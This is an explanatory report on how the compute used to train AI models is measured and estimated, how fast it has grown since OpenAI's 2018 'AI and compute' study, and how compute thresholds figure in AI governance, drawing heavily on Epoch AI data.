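# Measuring AI Training Compute: Growth Trends and Their Use in Compute Governance

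## Training compute and its place in AI policy

Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations that computers perform to train an AI model. As of September 2026, the largest training run known to Epoch AI, a research institute, was for xAI's language model Grok 4. It took roughly 5 × 10^26 operations, a five followed by 26 zeros. Researchers have tracked training compute closely since OpenAI's *AI and compute* (2018) reported that the largest runs were doubling in size every 3.4 months. Governments later set legal thresholds for training compute, above which developers have extra duties.

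Compute is one of three technical inputs to AI, along with data and algorithms. It gets so much attention partly because it is the easiest to measure. OpenAI called it "unusually quantifiable", and *Compute Trends Across Three Eras of Machine Learning* (Sevilla, Heim and colleagues, 2022) gives much the same reason for studying it. This makes compute a sensible place to start, but it is not evidence that compute matters more than data or algorithms.

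### What happens when a developer trains a model

A modern AI model is a neural network, which consists of layers of simple, connected processing units. Each connection has a weight, a number that sets how strongly one unit affects the next. Before training, the weights are more or less random and the output is useless. Training repeats a short cycle an immense number of times. The computer passes an example through the layers to get a prediction, such as the next word in a sentence. It compares the prediction with the right answer, works backwards through the layers to find how much each weight contributed to the error, and adjusts the weights slightly to reduce the error. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), an assessment by more than 100 independent experts, similarly describes training as adjusting the strength of connections whenever the model makes mistakes.

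Nearly all of the computation in training is multiplication and addition. Each unit in the network multiplies its incoming numbers by weights and sums the results, and the number of operations is the same whatever the subject of the text. Anyone who knows the network's design and the amount of training data can therefore calculate the total without observing the training run.

Training has two main stages. In pre-training, the model learns from billions or trillions of examples of text, images or sound, which takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. This produces a base model that has broad knowledge but is poor at handling requests. In post-training, developers make the model useful by fine-tuning it on selected examples and applying reinforcement learning, in which the model produces attempts and a scoring procedure rewards the better ones. The score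 may reflect human preferences or, in mathematics and programming, an automatic check of the answer.

After training, a model is run to produce outputs, which is called inference. Producing one answer uses a tiny fraction of the compute needed for a training run, but a popular model produces a great many answers. Sastry, Heim and colleagues (2024) judged in *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* that inference already took up the majority of all AI compute, and OpenAI had made the same observation in 2018. Training compute excludes inference. By convention, it also excludes the experiments and failed runs that come before the final training run, which produces the released model.

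These stages are less separate than they used to be. In 2024, Sastry and colleagues wrote that enhancements after pre-training typically need much less compute than pre-training itself. *The Hidden Cost of Thinking* (2026) accounted for the full development of one family of language models and found that reinforcement learning alone had used about 1.4 million chip-hours, or 17% of the total (not counting data that the developers had generated beforehand). Most of the chip time in reinforcement learning went to generating attempts, which is inference performed during training. This is a single pipeline, and the share at the largest companies could be quite different; few developers publish a breakdown. Still, a figure for pre-training alone can now miss a good part of the training compute. Reasoning systems, which write out intermediate steps before they answer, need more compute both in training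 and each time somebody uses them.

### Amounts and speeds

The unit of training compute is the FLOP, or floating-point operation, which is a single addition or multiplication in the number format that computers use for decimals. Our World in Data's *Notable AI models* explains that Epoch AI's database counts an operation as one FLOP regardless of its precision, and includes integer operations for older models, although these are not floating-point. A combined multiply-and-add counts as two FLOP.

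FLOP measures an amount of computation, while FLOP/s, operations per second, measures the speed of a chip or computer. The two relate as litres do to litres per minute. People often confuse them, partly because "FLOPs" with a lowercase s can mean either. A commenter on the LessWrong post *Avoid the abbreviation "FLOPs", use "FLOP" or "FLOP/s" instead* gives the example of GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model. Training it took on the order of 10^23 FLOP, and the fastest supercomputer at the time of the discussion managed about 10^18 FLOP/s. At full speed, that machine would have needed 100,000 seconds, or a little over a day, to do the training. Misreading 10^23 FLOP as a speed would imply a computer 100,000 times faster than that supercomputer. The same machine would have needed almost 16 years to train Grok 4.

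OpenAI's 2018 study used a larger unit, the petaflop/s-day, which it compared to the kilowatt-hour. Despite the "per second" in its name, the unit measures a total amount of computation. One petaflop/s-day is 10^15 operations per second sustained for a day (86,400 seconds), or about 8.6 × 10^19 FLOP, which OpenAI rounds to 10^20. Training Grok 4 took nearly six million petaflop/s-days.

### Growth rates and doubling times

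A quantity grows exponentially when it multiplies by the same factor in every equal stretch of time. If the largest training run today takes C operations and the yearly growth factor is g, then the largest run t years from now takes C × g^t. Some authors report g and others report the doubling time, and the conversion is

doubling time in months = 12 × ln 2 / ln g

where ln is the natural logarithm. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, a dashboard that the institute updated in November 2026, puts the growth of training compute for frontier language models at 5x a year since 2020. With ln 2 ≈ 0.693 and ln 5 ≈ 1.609, the doubling time is 5.2 months. To go the other way, count how many doublings fit into a year. A doubling time of 3.4 months allows 12 / 3.4 ≈ 3.53 of them, and 2^3.53 is about 11.5, so compute grows about 11.5x a year. A third way of stating the rate is in orders of magnitude, or factors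 of ten, per year.

| Growth per year | Orders of magnitude per year | Doubling time | Growth over five years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.4x | 0.15 | 24 months | 6x |
| 4x | 0.60 | 6.0 months | 1,000x |
| 5x | 0.70 | 5.2 months | 3,100x |
| 6x | 0.78 | 4.6 months | 7,800x |
| 11.5x | 1.06 | 3.4 months | 200,000x |

Small differences in doubling time compound into large differences in compute. From the same starting point, compute that doubles every 3.4 months is more than 60 times greater after five years than compute that doubles every 5.2 months. Epoch AI's 90% interval for its own growth estimate is 4x to 6x a year, and over five years the high end yields nearly eight times as much compute as the low end.

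Charts of training compute almost always use a logarithmic axis, on which each equal step up multiplies the value by ten. On an ordinary axis, the latest models would be so far above the earlier ones that the earlier ones would all appear close to zero. On a logarithmic axis, steady exponential growth appears as a straight line whose slope is the growth rate, so researchers fit a line to the logarithm of compute and calculate the doubling time from its slope. A logarithmic axis also makes large errors look small. An estimate that is wrong by a factor of three moves its point by only about half a step, on a chart that may span twenty steps.

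Nearly all of this literature compares the growth of training compute with Moore's law, the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years. Gordon Moore, later a co-founder of Intel, proposed a doubling every year in 1965 and changed it to two years in 1975. (The often-quoted figure of 18 months comes from a colleague, David House, who was predicting chip performance.) Sevilla and colleagues point out that writers on AI often simplify the law to computing performance doubling every two years, which is the version in the first row of the table. OpenAI used the comparison to show how unusual its own finding was. The largest training runs had grown more than 300,000-fold since 2012, whereas a two-year doubling would have given a factor of seven. The comparison is somewhat uneven, since Moore's law is about single chips and a training run can use any number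 of them, but it does show that better chips alone cannot explain growth this fast.

### Compute governance and the argument behind it

*To Govern AI, We Must Govern Compute* (2024), a commentary from the Washington think tank CNAS, defines compute governance as "using compute as a lever to pursue AI policy goals". These goals include limiting misuse, helping domestic industry and holding back a rival country. Sastry and colleagues attribute compute's appeal as a policy tool to four properties: large clusters of chips are hard to hide, physical chips can be kept from particular buyers, computing power can be measured, and a handful of companies dominate key steps in making the chips. Data, algorithms and trained models are far harder to control because they are easy to copy. Governments already restrict chip exports, pay for national computing centres and require reports from developers whose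 training runs pass a compute threshold.

Not all of this depends on measuring training compute. An export ban on chips works, or fails to, without anyone estimating the size of a training run. Thresholds are another matter, and the reasoning that leads to them has four links:

1. It is possible to measure how much compute a training run took.
2. The size of the largest runs grows at a regular rate.
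3. The size of a run predicts how capable the model will be.
4. Size can therefore anchor policy, by picking out the models that deserve oversight.

A developer can count the operations it uses in training, and a reporting law can rely on that count. Outsiders who want to follow the whole industry mostly have to estimate. Some policies require a regulator to check what a developer reports or to control the hardware directly. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) criticizes the main policy instruments for assuming that such checks and controls are technically feasible without demonstrating it.

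The second link, regular growth, differs from the others because a threshold could pick out the right models even if compute grew irregularly. The growth rate determines how long the threshold keeps doing so. Suppose a legislature sets the threshold at ten times the compute of the largest training run at the time. At 5x growth a year, the largest run reaches it in about 17 months. At 11.5x a year it takes 11 months, and at the pace of Moore's law more than six and a half years. In the first two cases, a rule that takes two years to pass could already be out of date when it does.

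The argument depends most on the third link, between training compute and capability. OpenAI chose to study compute per model because it believed this was "the number most likely to correlate to how powerful our best models are", which was a judgement at the time and not a result of the study. Scaling laws, which are fitted formulas relating compute to a model's prediction error, have since given the link some mathematical support. But Sastry and colleagues, who favour a role for compute in governance, call training compute only a high-level proxy for capability. A more recent concern, raised in the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, is that improvements since January 2025 have increasingly come from post-training and from extra compute at the time of use, rather than from larger models alone.

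### Epoch AI, the main source of the data

Most of the numbers in this field come from Epoch AI, a nonprofit that began in 2021 as a group of volunteers collecting data on AI models. According to Epoch AI's *Making sense of AI*, the volunteers founded the organisation after the success of their 2022 paper on training compute, by Sevilla and colleagues. Its database now covers more than 3,500 models, from the 1950s to the present. Epoch AI calls a model notable if it advanced the state of the art, gathered many citations, had over a million monthly users, was historically significant or cost more than a million dollars to develop. Frontier models are those that ranked among the top ten in training compute when they were released.

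Epoch AI is the main source of data on training compute, so two publications may agree on a growth rate only because they drew on the same estimates. Our World in Data, a widely used statistics site, republishes Epoch AI's figures in its charts of training compute, and Sastry and colleagues cite the same database. Jaime Sevilla, Epoch AI's director, wrote in the institute's *What is Epoch?* (2025) that no other organisation occupied its niche.

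Epoch AI's funding is also concentrated. Its *Our Funding* lists about $47.8 million in grants from the philanthropic funder Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy) between June 2022 and October 2026, and a little over $2 million in other donations with a stated amount. Epoch AI also does paid work for companies whose models it tracks, including OpenAI, Google DeepMind and xAI, and for public bodies such as the EU AI Office and the British government. It invests part of its funds in semiconductor and AI stocks. It says that it does not lobby or recommend policies, and that it insists on editorial independence over anything it publishes with a partner. Its disclosure has been inadequate at least once. In the same 2025 piece, Sevilla admitted that while the institute was building a mathematics benchmark for OpenAI, it told contributors who was funding the work only if they asked.

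There is also some overlap between the people who measure compute and those who argue for governing it. Lennart Heim, one of the seven founders named in Epoch AI's *Announcing Epoch*, later became a lead author of the 2024 paper on compute governance. Girish Sastry, its first author, gave Epoch AI $100,000 in 2025 for research on robotics. These ties seem unlikely to raise or lower the estimate for a particular model, but they could plausibly influence which questions get studied. The best protection is that the data are free to download and the entries include notes on how the estimates were made, so a sceptic can redo the arithmetic.

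## How the compute of a training run is estimated

Researchers have two standard ways to estimate training compute. They can count the operations that a model's design and training data require, or they can work out how many operations the chips performed during training. OpenAI used both in its 2018 study, and Epoch AI's *Estimating training compute of deep learning models* explains them step by step. Both work well when the developer publishes the inputs. For many leading models, developers no longer do, so researchers have to rely on leaks, spending figures or comparisons with similar models.

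### Counting operations

Take a single connection in the network. As an example passes forward through the layers, the computer multiplies an incoming number by the connection's weight and adds the result to a running sum, which makes two operations. Working backwards through the layers takes about twice as many. For each layer, the computer has to find how the error depends on the weights, so that it can adjust them. It also has to find how the error depends on the layer's inputs, so that it can carry the error back to the layer before. Each of these calculations costs roughly as much as the forward pass, so one training example takes about 2 × 3 = 6 operations per connection. Adjusting the weights adds little, because developers usually do it once for a large batch of examples. This gives

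training compute ≈ 2 × connections × 3 × examples × epochs

where an epoch is one pass through the whole training set.

Language models allow a shortcut. Their examples are tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and a standard network uses nearly all its parameters (mostly weights) once per token. The number of connections is then close to the number of parameters, N. If D is the total number of tokens that the model processes, including repeats, the formula becomes

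training compute ≈ 6 × N × D

Meta reports that Llama 3.1 405B, its largest model of 2024, has 405 billion parameters and was pre-trained on 15.6 trillion tokens. The compute estimate for pre-training alone is therefore 6 × (4.05 × 10^11) × (1.56 × 10^13) ≈ 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), Meta's own paper, gives the same figure, but Meta may well have used the same formula, so the match is not independent confirmation.

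The shortcut fails when a model's number of parameters differs from its number of connections. Convolutional networks, which process images, apply the same weights at many positions, so they perform far more operations than one would expect from their parameter count. The table that turns words into numbers has parameters but involves no arithmetic. In a mixture-of-experts model, each token passes through only some parts of the network, so N should include only the parameters active for that token. *UberWeb* (2026), a study of training data for multilingual models, counts only active parameters and still calls 6ND the standard approximation.

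The formula also leaves out most of the computation in attention, the step in which the model relates tokens to one another. This computation grows with the length of the text. For a Llama model with 8 billion parameters and 15 trillion training tokens, *UberWeb* calculates 7.2 × 10^23 FLOP. *Scaling with Collapse* (2025), a paper on training families of models, lists Llama 3 8B with the same parameter and token counts at 9.5 × 10^23, about 30% more, and the difference is probably due to attention. An error of this size matters little for a trend over several orders of magnitude, but it could put a model that is close to a legal threshold on the wrong side of it.

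### Counting chip time

The alternative needs no knowledge of the network's design:

training compute ≈ chips × time × peak speed × utilisation

Peak speed comes from the manufacturer's data sheet. Utilisation is the fraction of that speed that the chips reach in practice. Chips never reach full speed because they spend time waiting for data from memory or other chips, and because developers cannot divide the work perfectly among thousands of them. Epoch AI collected reported rates of 25% for GPT-3 and 56.5% for LaMDA, a Google language model. Epoch AI's *Estimation*, the part of its database documentation on these methods, gives a usual range of 30% to 50% for large runs. Guessing within that range produces only a modest error.

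The number format can matter more, since a chip runs several times faster with short, less precise numbers than with long ones. OpenAI stated that its image model ImageGPT took roughly 2,500 chip-days on Nvidia V100s but did not specify the format. Epoch AI assumed 16-bit numbers, because a large company trained the model in 2020, and estimated 8.1 × 10^21 FLOP. For MedBERT, a medical language model, it judged that missing details about the format and chip features could change the estimate by a factor of four.

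AlexNet, the image-recognition network of 2012 with which OpenAI began its trend, shows the two methods side by side. A forward pass takes 0.75 billion multiply-and-adds per image, and the developers went through 1.2 million images 90 times. Multiplying these numbers together, then by two for multiplying and adding and by three for the forward and backward passes, gives OpenAI's figure of 0.0054 petaflop/s-days, or about 4.7 × 10^17 FLOP. For the chip-time estimate, OpenAI took two graphics chips with a peak of 1.58 × 10^12 FLOP/s each, a training time of five and a half days and an assumed utilisation of 33%. The result was 0.0058 petaflop/s-days. (The inputs as printed give 0.0056 and 0.0057, presumably because OpenAI rounded them.)

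OpenAI repeated the comparison for several other models, and Epoch AI has done so for Meta's Llama 2 70B. In petaflop/s-days, the results are:

| Model | Counting operations | Chip time | Larger ÷ smaller |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 0.0054 | 0.0058 | 1.1 |
| Seq2Seq | 0.085 | 0.093 | 1.1 |
| VGG | 0.098 | 0.12 | 1.2 |
| DeepSpeech2 | 0.30 | 0.25 | 1.2 |
| Neural Architecture Search | 22 | 31 | 1.4 |
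| Llama 2 70B | 9,700 | 8,900 | 1.1 |

The two methods agree to well within the factor of two to three that OpenAI was aiming for. The agreement depends partly on the assumed utilisation. OpenAI used 50% for the speech-recognition system DeepSpeech2, and with its usual 33% the chip-time estimate would have been only about half the operation count. The comparison was also possible only because these models are well documented. Where information was missing, OpenAI had to guess. It knew the chips and training time for a research version of a translation system, but the production version had used 100 to 1,000 times as much data and passed through it once instead of ten times, which implied 10 to 100 times as much compute. OpenAI multiplied the research version's compute by the geometric mean, about 32, and plotted the result as a single point.

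Epoch AI prefers operation counts when it has enough information for them, because chip-time estimates usually include an assumed utilisation rate. Its database records actual utilisation for only 63 of 3,731 models.

### When the developer publishes nothing

Companies have disclosed less about their models as the models have become more important. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), an annual survey of the field, says that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have stopped publishing parameter counts, dataset sizes and training times for several of their most compute-intensive models. The average score on the Foundation Model Transparency Index, which measures how much companies disclose, fell from 58 in 2024 to 40 in 2025, and Stanford HAI lists computing resources among the major gaps.

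Leaks can fill in some of the missing inputs. OpenAI never published the compute for GPT-4, its flagship model of 2023, but Epoch AI used secondhand reports to estimate what hardware OpenAI had used and for how long. From these estimates it calculated the 2.1 × 10^25 FLOP given in its mid-2025 list of models above 10^25 FLOP. The arithmetic is as simple as for AlexNet, but nobody outside OpenAI can check the inputs.

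Training compute can also be estimated from spending. Epoch AI estimated the compute of the French model Mistral Large from its reported training cost and the price at which a cloud provider rented out chips. For Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, it had only a comment about a cost of "a few tens of millions of dollars", which it turned into a range from 1.1 × 10^25 to 1.0 × 10^26 FLOP. Some developers also compare a model's compute with that of another model. Inflection AI stated that Inflection-2.5 had used 40% of the compute of GPT-4, which would be 8.4 × 10^24 FLOP. But its predecessor had used 10^25 FLOP by the company's own account and performed worse, so Epoch AI entered 10^25 for the newer model too. This is a reasonable guess, but it places the model exactly at the list's threshold.

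A developer can hide a model's design more easily than the data centre used to train it. Epoch AI estimated the training compute of GPT-4.5, which OpenAI released in early 2025, from satellite images of a Microsoft site in Arizona and an outside estimate of the site's size. It estimated that training used 40,000 to 100,000 Nvidia H100 chips for 90 to 165 days, with each range spanning the 10th to 90th percentiles.

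When even this kind of evidence is missing, Epoch AI estimates compute from benchmark scores. For each benchmark, it fits an S-shaped curve of score against compute, using models whose compute it knows. It then finds the compute on each curve that matches the score of the model with undisclosed compute, and takes the median over all benchmarks. To test the method, Epoch AI left out models with known compute one at a time and estimated their compute from the rest. The estimates were off by a factor of 2.2 on average, with a 90% range of 1.1 to 5.0. In the worst case it reported, it estimated 4.6 × 10^24 FLOP for DeepSeek-V2, when the true figure was 1.0 × 10^24.

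That is better than one might expect, but the test may overstate the method's accuracy. The models with known compute come mostly from developers that publish their details, while the method is needed for companies that do not. If those companies get more performance from each operation, the method will overestimate their models' training compute. Epoch AI declined to apply it to Google's Gemini 2.0 Pro for this reason, and to reasoning models because they use extra compute when they answer. The estimates also rest on the assumption that compute predicts performance, so they cannot be used as evidence for it, and Epoch AI tells users to filter them out of such analyses.

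Indirect estimates of training compute can differ widely, as they do for GPT-4.5. The mid-2025 list gives 6.4 × 10^25 FLOP, estimated from the model's benchmark scores. An H100 peaks at about 10^15 FLOP/s with 16-bit numbers, so at 40% utilisation the cluster sizes and durations above imply between 1.2 × 10^26 and 5.7 × 10^26 FLOP. This range somewhat exaggerates the spread because it pairs the smallest cluster with the shortest duration and the largest cluster with the longest. Even so, its low end is nearly twice the benchmark estimate, and its high end is about nine times that estimate.

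*Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026) proposes inferring a closed model's parameter count from how many facts it can state correctly. If the method proves reliable, it would supply N in the formula 6ND but leave D unknown.

### How uncertain the estimates are

Epoch AI gives each of its estimates one of three grades. Each grade corresponds to a 90% interval, so the true value should fall outside the interval about one time in ten.

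| Grade | Error in either direction | Range around an estimate of 10^25 FLOP | Typical basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confident | 3x | 3.3 × 10^24 to 3 × 10^25 | Published figures, or only utilisation assumed |
| Likely | 10x | 10^24 to 10^26 | Several details ambiguous |
| Speculative | 31x | 3.2 × 10^23 to 3.1 × 10^26 | Plausible ranges for training time and hardware |

The documentation gives GPT-4 as an example of a speculative estimate. Epoch AI's *Data on AI Models* explains that such estimates are marked with a small question mark on the charts, and that some are based on statements as vague as "months" of training or "trillions" of data points. The grades are judgements about how good the inputs are. Developers rarely publish the true number afterwards, so there has been little opportunity to check whether nine out of ten values fall within the stated range.

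As of November 2026, Epoch AI's database has a training compute figure for 1,429 of its 3,731 models, or 38%. Many of the models without a figure are minor, so Epoch AI's mid-2025 list of models above 10^25 FLOP is a better guide to the frontier. Of the 33 models on that list, 25 have a figure. Epoch AI included the other eight because of their performance and their developers' access to computing power. Only nine of the 33 models have an estimate that Epoch AI marked as high-precision.

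None of those nine models comes from OpenAI, Anthropic or Google, although these companies account for 19 of the 33. All eight models without a figure come from OpenAI or Google. So the good estimates are mainly for Meta, xAI, Nvidia and several Chinese developers, and the data are thinnest for the companies that matter most to policy. Epoch AI also found 22 other models that it thought were below 10^25 FLOP, but it could not confidently rule out that they were above it.

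### What belongs in the total

Even with complete records, two careful people could get different totals for the same model, because they have to decide what to include. These decisions used to matter little, since pre-training took far more compute than everything else.

In reinforcement learning, each token that the model writes in an attempt requires only a forward pass, about 2 operations per parameter. Training on that token adds the usual 6. Attempts that the developer discards also use compute. Epoch AI's guidance allows contributors to calculate compute either from chip-hours, which include discarded attempts, or from the number of weight adjustments, which does not. Chips usually run further below their peak when they generate text than when they train on it, so an estimate from chip-hours would be too high if it used the utilisation rate from pre-training.

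**Distillation.** Here a small model learns to imitate the outputs of a larger one, its teacher. *Scaling with Collapse* lists Google's Gemma 3 12B at 1.3 × 10^24 FLOP if one counts only the small model's own training. Adding the teacher's forward passes brings the total to 2.5 × 10^24, and adding the teacher's own training brings it to 5.8 × 10^24, more than four times the original figure. (The last step adds almost exactly the amount that *Scaling with Collapse* gives for the 27-billion-parameter Gemma 3, so the calculation apparently treats that model as the teacher.)

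**Synthetic data.** A larger model can also write training material for a smaller one, and Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) raises the question of whether the larger model's training compute should then count towards the smaller one's total. Meta used Llama 3.1 405B to improve its smaller models in post-training. Counting all of the 405B model's training compute towards the 8-billion-parameter version would raise the smaller model's total more than fiftyfold. That seems absurd for a model that anyone can run on a single chip, and it would count the same training run again for every model that benefited from it. But leaving the larger model out would omit compute that the smaller one needed to become as good as it is.

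An H100 can perform about twice as many 8-bit operations per second as 16-bit ones, and the usual FLOP count isn't adjusted for precision. A developer that switches to 8-bit training on the same cluster for the same length of time can therefore report up to twice the compute, though nobody would expect the model to be as good as one trained with twice as many 16-bit operations.

To save memory, developers often have the chips discard intermediate results and recalculate them when needed. Epoch AI keeps two utilisation fields, one for all operations the hardware performs, including this repeated work, and one for only those that contribute to the trained model. It prefers the second.

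By convention, estimates of a model's training compute exclude experiments and abandoned runs, which use large amounts of compute. Epoch AI estimated from press reports that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on compute for research and development in 2024. It estimated that the final training run of GPT-4.5 cost between about $130 million and $1.2 billion, depending on assumptions about cluster size, duration and rental price. Training compute as researchers define it may therefore cover a fairly small part of what a company does with its chips.

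Most of these questions have no single right answer, and laws that set compute thresholds need their own counting rules. For trend research, consistency matters more than the particular choice. If every estimate were 30% too low, the growth rate would be the same. But if the counting method omits a part of training that used to be negligible and that part becomes significant, measured growth falls behind actual growth. Post-training is the part most likely to cause this error.

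### GPT-5 and the unknown share of post-training

Epoch AI concluded that the final training run of OpenAI's GPT-5, released in August 2025, very likely took less compute than that of GPT-4.5. It had no published parameter or token counts, so it relied on indirect evidence. Developers of most language models had used about 100 times as much compute for pre-training as for post-training, but from around September 2024, new methods for reasoning models made it worthwhile to use far more for post-training. Epoch AI believed that OpenAI had applied these methods to a smaller model than GPT-4.5 and had scaled up post-training as far as its time, data and compute for experiments allowed.

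If P is the compute for pre-training and r is the ratio of post-training to pre-training compute, the total is P × (1 + r). When r is 0.01, as in older models, ignoring post-training underestimates the total by about 1%. For OpenAI's first reasoning models, Epoch AI assumed r was between 0.01 and 0.3. By the time of GPT-5, r could have been higher.

OpenAI has not disclosed P for GPT-5 either. Suppose for illustration that it was in the range Epoch AI gives for the earlier GPT-4o, from 10^25 to 5 × 10^25 FLOP. If r was 0.01, the total has the same fivefold range. If r could be as high as 1, meaning as much post-training as pre-training, the total ranges tenfold, from 10^25 to 10^26 FLOP. Epoch AI also mentions an estimate that developers could scale up this kind of post-training tenfold every four months. Starting from 0.01 in September 2024, that pace would have brought r to between 5 and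 6 by August 2025, and the top of the total's range to more than 3 × 10^26 FLOP.

That would overlap with the hardware-based range for GPT-4.5. Epoch AI had reasons to doubt that OpenAI got that far, partly because suitable training problems take time and effort to build, and its ranking of the two models is probably right. But the ranking depends on a judgement about how much post-training OpenAI did before the release, which cannot be calculated from the number of parameters and pre-training tokens.

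## The 2018 finding of a 3.4-month doubling time

In *AI and compute*, published by OpenAI on 16 May 2018, Dario Amodei and Danny Hernandez concluded that the compute used in the largest training runs had doubled every 3.4 months since 2012. They based this on a line fitted to figures for 15 systems. These figures were easier to estimate than GPT-5's compute is, because most developers still described their training runs in public and the people who had built the systems confirmed most of the estimates.

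### The 15 systems and the arithmetic

OpenAI's chart, *AlexNet to AlphaGo Zero*, runs from AlexNet to AlphaGo Zero and AlphaZero, two DeepMind systems that learned board games by playing against themselves. Many of the systems in between recognise images, and others translate text, transcribe speech or play video games. To be included, a system had to be relatively well known, use a lot of compute for its time, and come with enough information to estimate that compute.

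AlphaGo Zero used over 300,000 times as much compute as AlexNet, which is consistent with a doubling time of 3.4 months. A 300,000-fold increase is about 18.2 doublings (2^18.2 ≈ 300,000), which would take 62 months at that rate. AlexNet dates from September 2012, and DeepMind published AlphaGo Zero 61 months later, in October 2017, and AlphaZero 63 months later, in December 2017. Multiplying AlexNet's 0.0054 petaflop/s-days by 300,000 gives about 1,600 petaflop/s-days for AlphaGo Zero, or 1.4 × 10^23 FLOP.

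OpenAI first gave the doubling time as 3.5 months. The research project AI Impacts copied the original wording a day after publication, and its *Trend in compute used in training for headline AI results* (2018) preserves a caption with the more exact figure of 3.43 months, which rounds to 3.4. The original text also gave Moore's law an 18-month doubling time, which would have meant 12-fold growth over the period. OpenAI later changed this to two years and sevenfold growth. These small corrections did not affect the main finding, but both sets of numbers soon circulated.

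### Why they measured single training runs

Amodei and Hernandez tracked the compute used to train each model, rather than the speed of the best chip or the capacity of the largest data centre. A chip's speed does not reflect how many chips a developer uses together, and a single model could not necessarily use all of a data centre's capacity.

OpenAI divided the history of AI training into four periods, based on how many chips one model could use. Before 2012, researchers rarely trained networks on graphics chips. From 2012 to 2014, few groups had the infrastructure to combine many chips, so most results used one to eight and took 0.001 to 0.1 petaflop/s-days. From 2014 to 2016, large projects used 10 to 100 chips, which were also faster, and reached 0.1 to 10 petaflop/s-days.

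At that point, adding chips brought less and less benefit. Researchers usually divide the work by giving each chip a copy of the network and different examples, then combining the adjustments that the copies propose. Beyond a certain number of examples per adjustment, more examples hardly improve it. In 2016 and 2017, researchers found ways around this limit, such as learning to train with far larger batches of examples. In architecture search, they trained thousands of candidate networks to find the best design, and in expert iteration, a system generated its own training material by searching for good moves. Chips designed for AI and faster connections between them also helped.

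"AI and Compute" said that compute was easier to measure than data or algorithms. It also said that more compute seemed to lead predictably to better performance in many areas, though it sometimes just exposed the weaknesses of existing algorithms. The study presented no performance data to support this, so it is evidence about the compute used in AI but not about how compute affects performance.

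### What they said about accuracy and the future

Amodei and Hernandez aimed for estimates accurate to within a factor of two or three. Errors of that size have little effect on the doubling time because the trend covers 18 doublings. If their figure for AlphaGo Zero were three times too high, the doubling time from AlexNet to AlphaGo Zero would be about 3.7 months, and if it were three times too low, about 3.1.

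"AI and Compute" did not predict how long the growth would last, saying that past trends "are not sufficient to predict how long the trend will continue into the ...". It said that cost and physics would eventually limit the growth, but it also gave several reasons why the growth could continue, including new AI chips and ways of combining recent methods. It concluded that it would be a mistake to be confident that the trend would not continue in the short term. This is a weaker claim than a forecast of continued growth, and OpenAI's staff sometimes confused the two.

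"AI and Compute" made an equally general request to policymakers. It called for work on safety and on malicious uses of AI to start immediately, because capabilities might increase rapidly.

### The 2019 addendum

In November 2019, Girish Sastry and other OpenAI researchers extended the data back to 1959 by adding about ten older systems, beginning with the perceptron, an early neural network. Compute in these systems had doubled roughly every two years, in line with Moore's law. The researchers therefore distinguished a first era up to 2012 from a modern era with a 3.4-month doubling time. They saw little effect from the "AI winters", periods when funding and interest collapsed, but their data left out expert systems, the hand-written rule programs that had attracted much of the investment.

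The evidence for the first era is thinner than for the second. OpenAI aimed only for the right order of magnitude in the older estimates, because many papers had omitted details of the computers. After the perceptron, the next system on the chart is NETtalk, a 1980s program that learned to pronounce English text, so the chart has only one point for roughly the first 25 years. The break between the eras also falls where the original sample begins. The acceleration after 2012 is far too large to be explained by where the sample begins, but the data do not show exactly when the break occurred. Sastry and colleagues thought it was difficult to draw a strong conclusion from the data alone.

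OpenAI's policy request had become more specific. It said policymakers should consider increasing funding for academic AI research, since some AI research was becoming too expensive for universities. In a footnote, OpenAI mentioned that it had also proposed dedicated computing clusters where academia and industry could jointly test the safety of AI systems. OpenAI did not ask governments in either text to supervise large training runs.

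### How much 15 systems can show

A sample of systems that used a lot of compute is suitable for studying the most ambitious projects, but it can't support conclusions about AI research in general. Amodei and Hernandez acknowledged this and listed six influential results that had needed little compute. One was *Attention Is All You Need*, the June 2017 paper that introduced the transformer, the design behind today's language models. Training its model took 0.089 petaflop/s-days, about 1/18,000 of the compute used for AlphaGo Zero, which followed four months later.

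OpenAI also applied the rule loosely. DQN, a DeepMind system that learned to play Atari games in 2013, used 2.7 × 10^-5 petaflop/s-days, about 1/200 of what AlexNet had used the year before. A very low point near the start makes a fitted line steeper, which could matter with only 15 points. OpenAI published no confidence interval for the slope.

The three newest systems on the trend line are a bigger concern because they all play games: AlphaGo Zero, AlphaZero and OpenAI's bot for the video game Dota 2. A system that learns by playing against itself produces its own training examples, so its developers can keep adding compute without running out of data. In 2017, developers of translation or image-recognition systems could not do this so easily. When Epoch AI later fitted a slowdown in the growth of compute, it excluded AlphaGo Zero and the related AlphaGo Master. Epoch AI's *Training compute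 of frontier AI models* warns that the growth rates are sensitive to how such outliers are treated.

OpenAI's published estimates allow a rough check of how much the doubling time depends on the endpoint. The table gives the doubling time from AlexNet to AlphaGo Zero, and from AlexNet to each of three systems from late 2016 that do not play games.

| Last system | Published | Compute relative to AlexNet | Implied doubling time |
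|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo Zero | October 2017 | 300,000x | 3.4 months |
| Neural Machine Translation | September 2016 | 14,600x | 3.5 months |
| Neural Architecture Search | November 2016 | 4,100x | 4.2 months |
| Xception | October 2016 | 930x | 5.0 months |

The translation system gives almost the same answer as AlphaGo Zero, so the result does not depend on Go alone. But OpenAI had to guess the translation system's compute within a tenfold range, and the ends of that range give doubling times of 3.9 and 3.1 months. A line fitted to all 15 points is less sensitive to an error in any one of them than a calculation from two points. Growth was clearly much faster than Moore's law, but any doubling time between three and five months seems defensible from these data, so the 3.4-month figure is not precise to a tenth of a month.

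### How the figure spread

The Chinese technology publication Synced covered the study the next day in *AI Doubling Its Compute Every 3.5 Months*. The article attributes the growth largely to better hardware, whereas Amodei and Hernandez had attributed it primarily to researchers using and paying for more chips. It names AlphaZero as the system with the 300,000-fold increase, gives AlexNet's compute in "petaflops per day", which confuses an amount with a speed, and omits the error range. It also includes criticism from Jeremy Howard, a co-founder of the teaching and research group fast.ai, who thought the chart showed only that researchers had more resources and liked to use them. Will Knight of MIT Technology Review doubted that capabilities would always advance in step with computing power.

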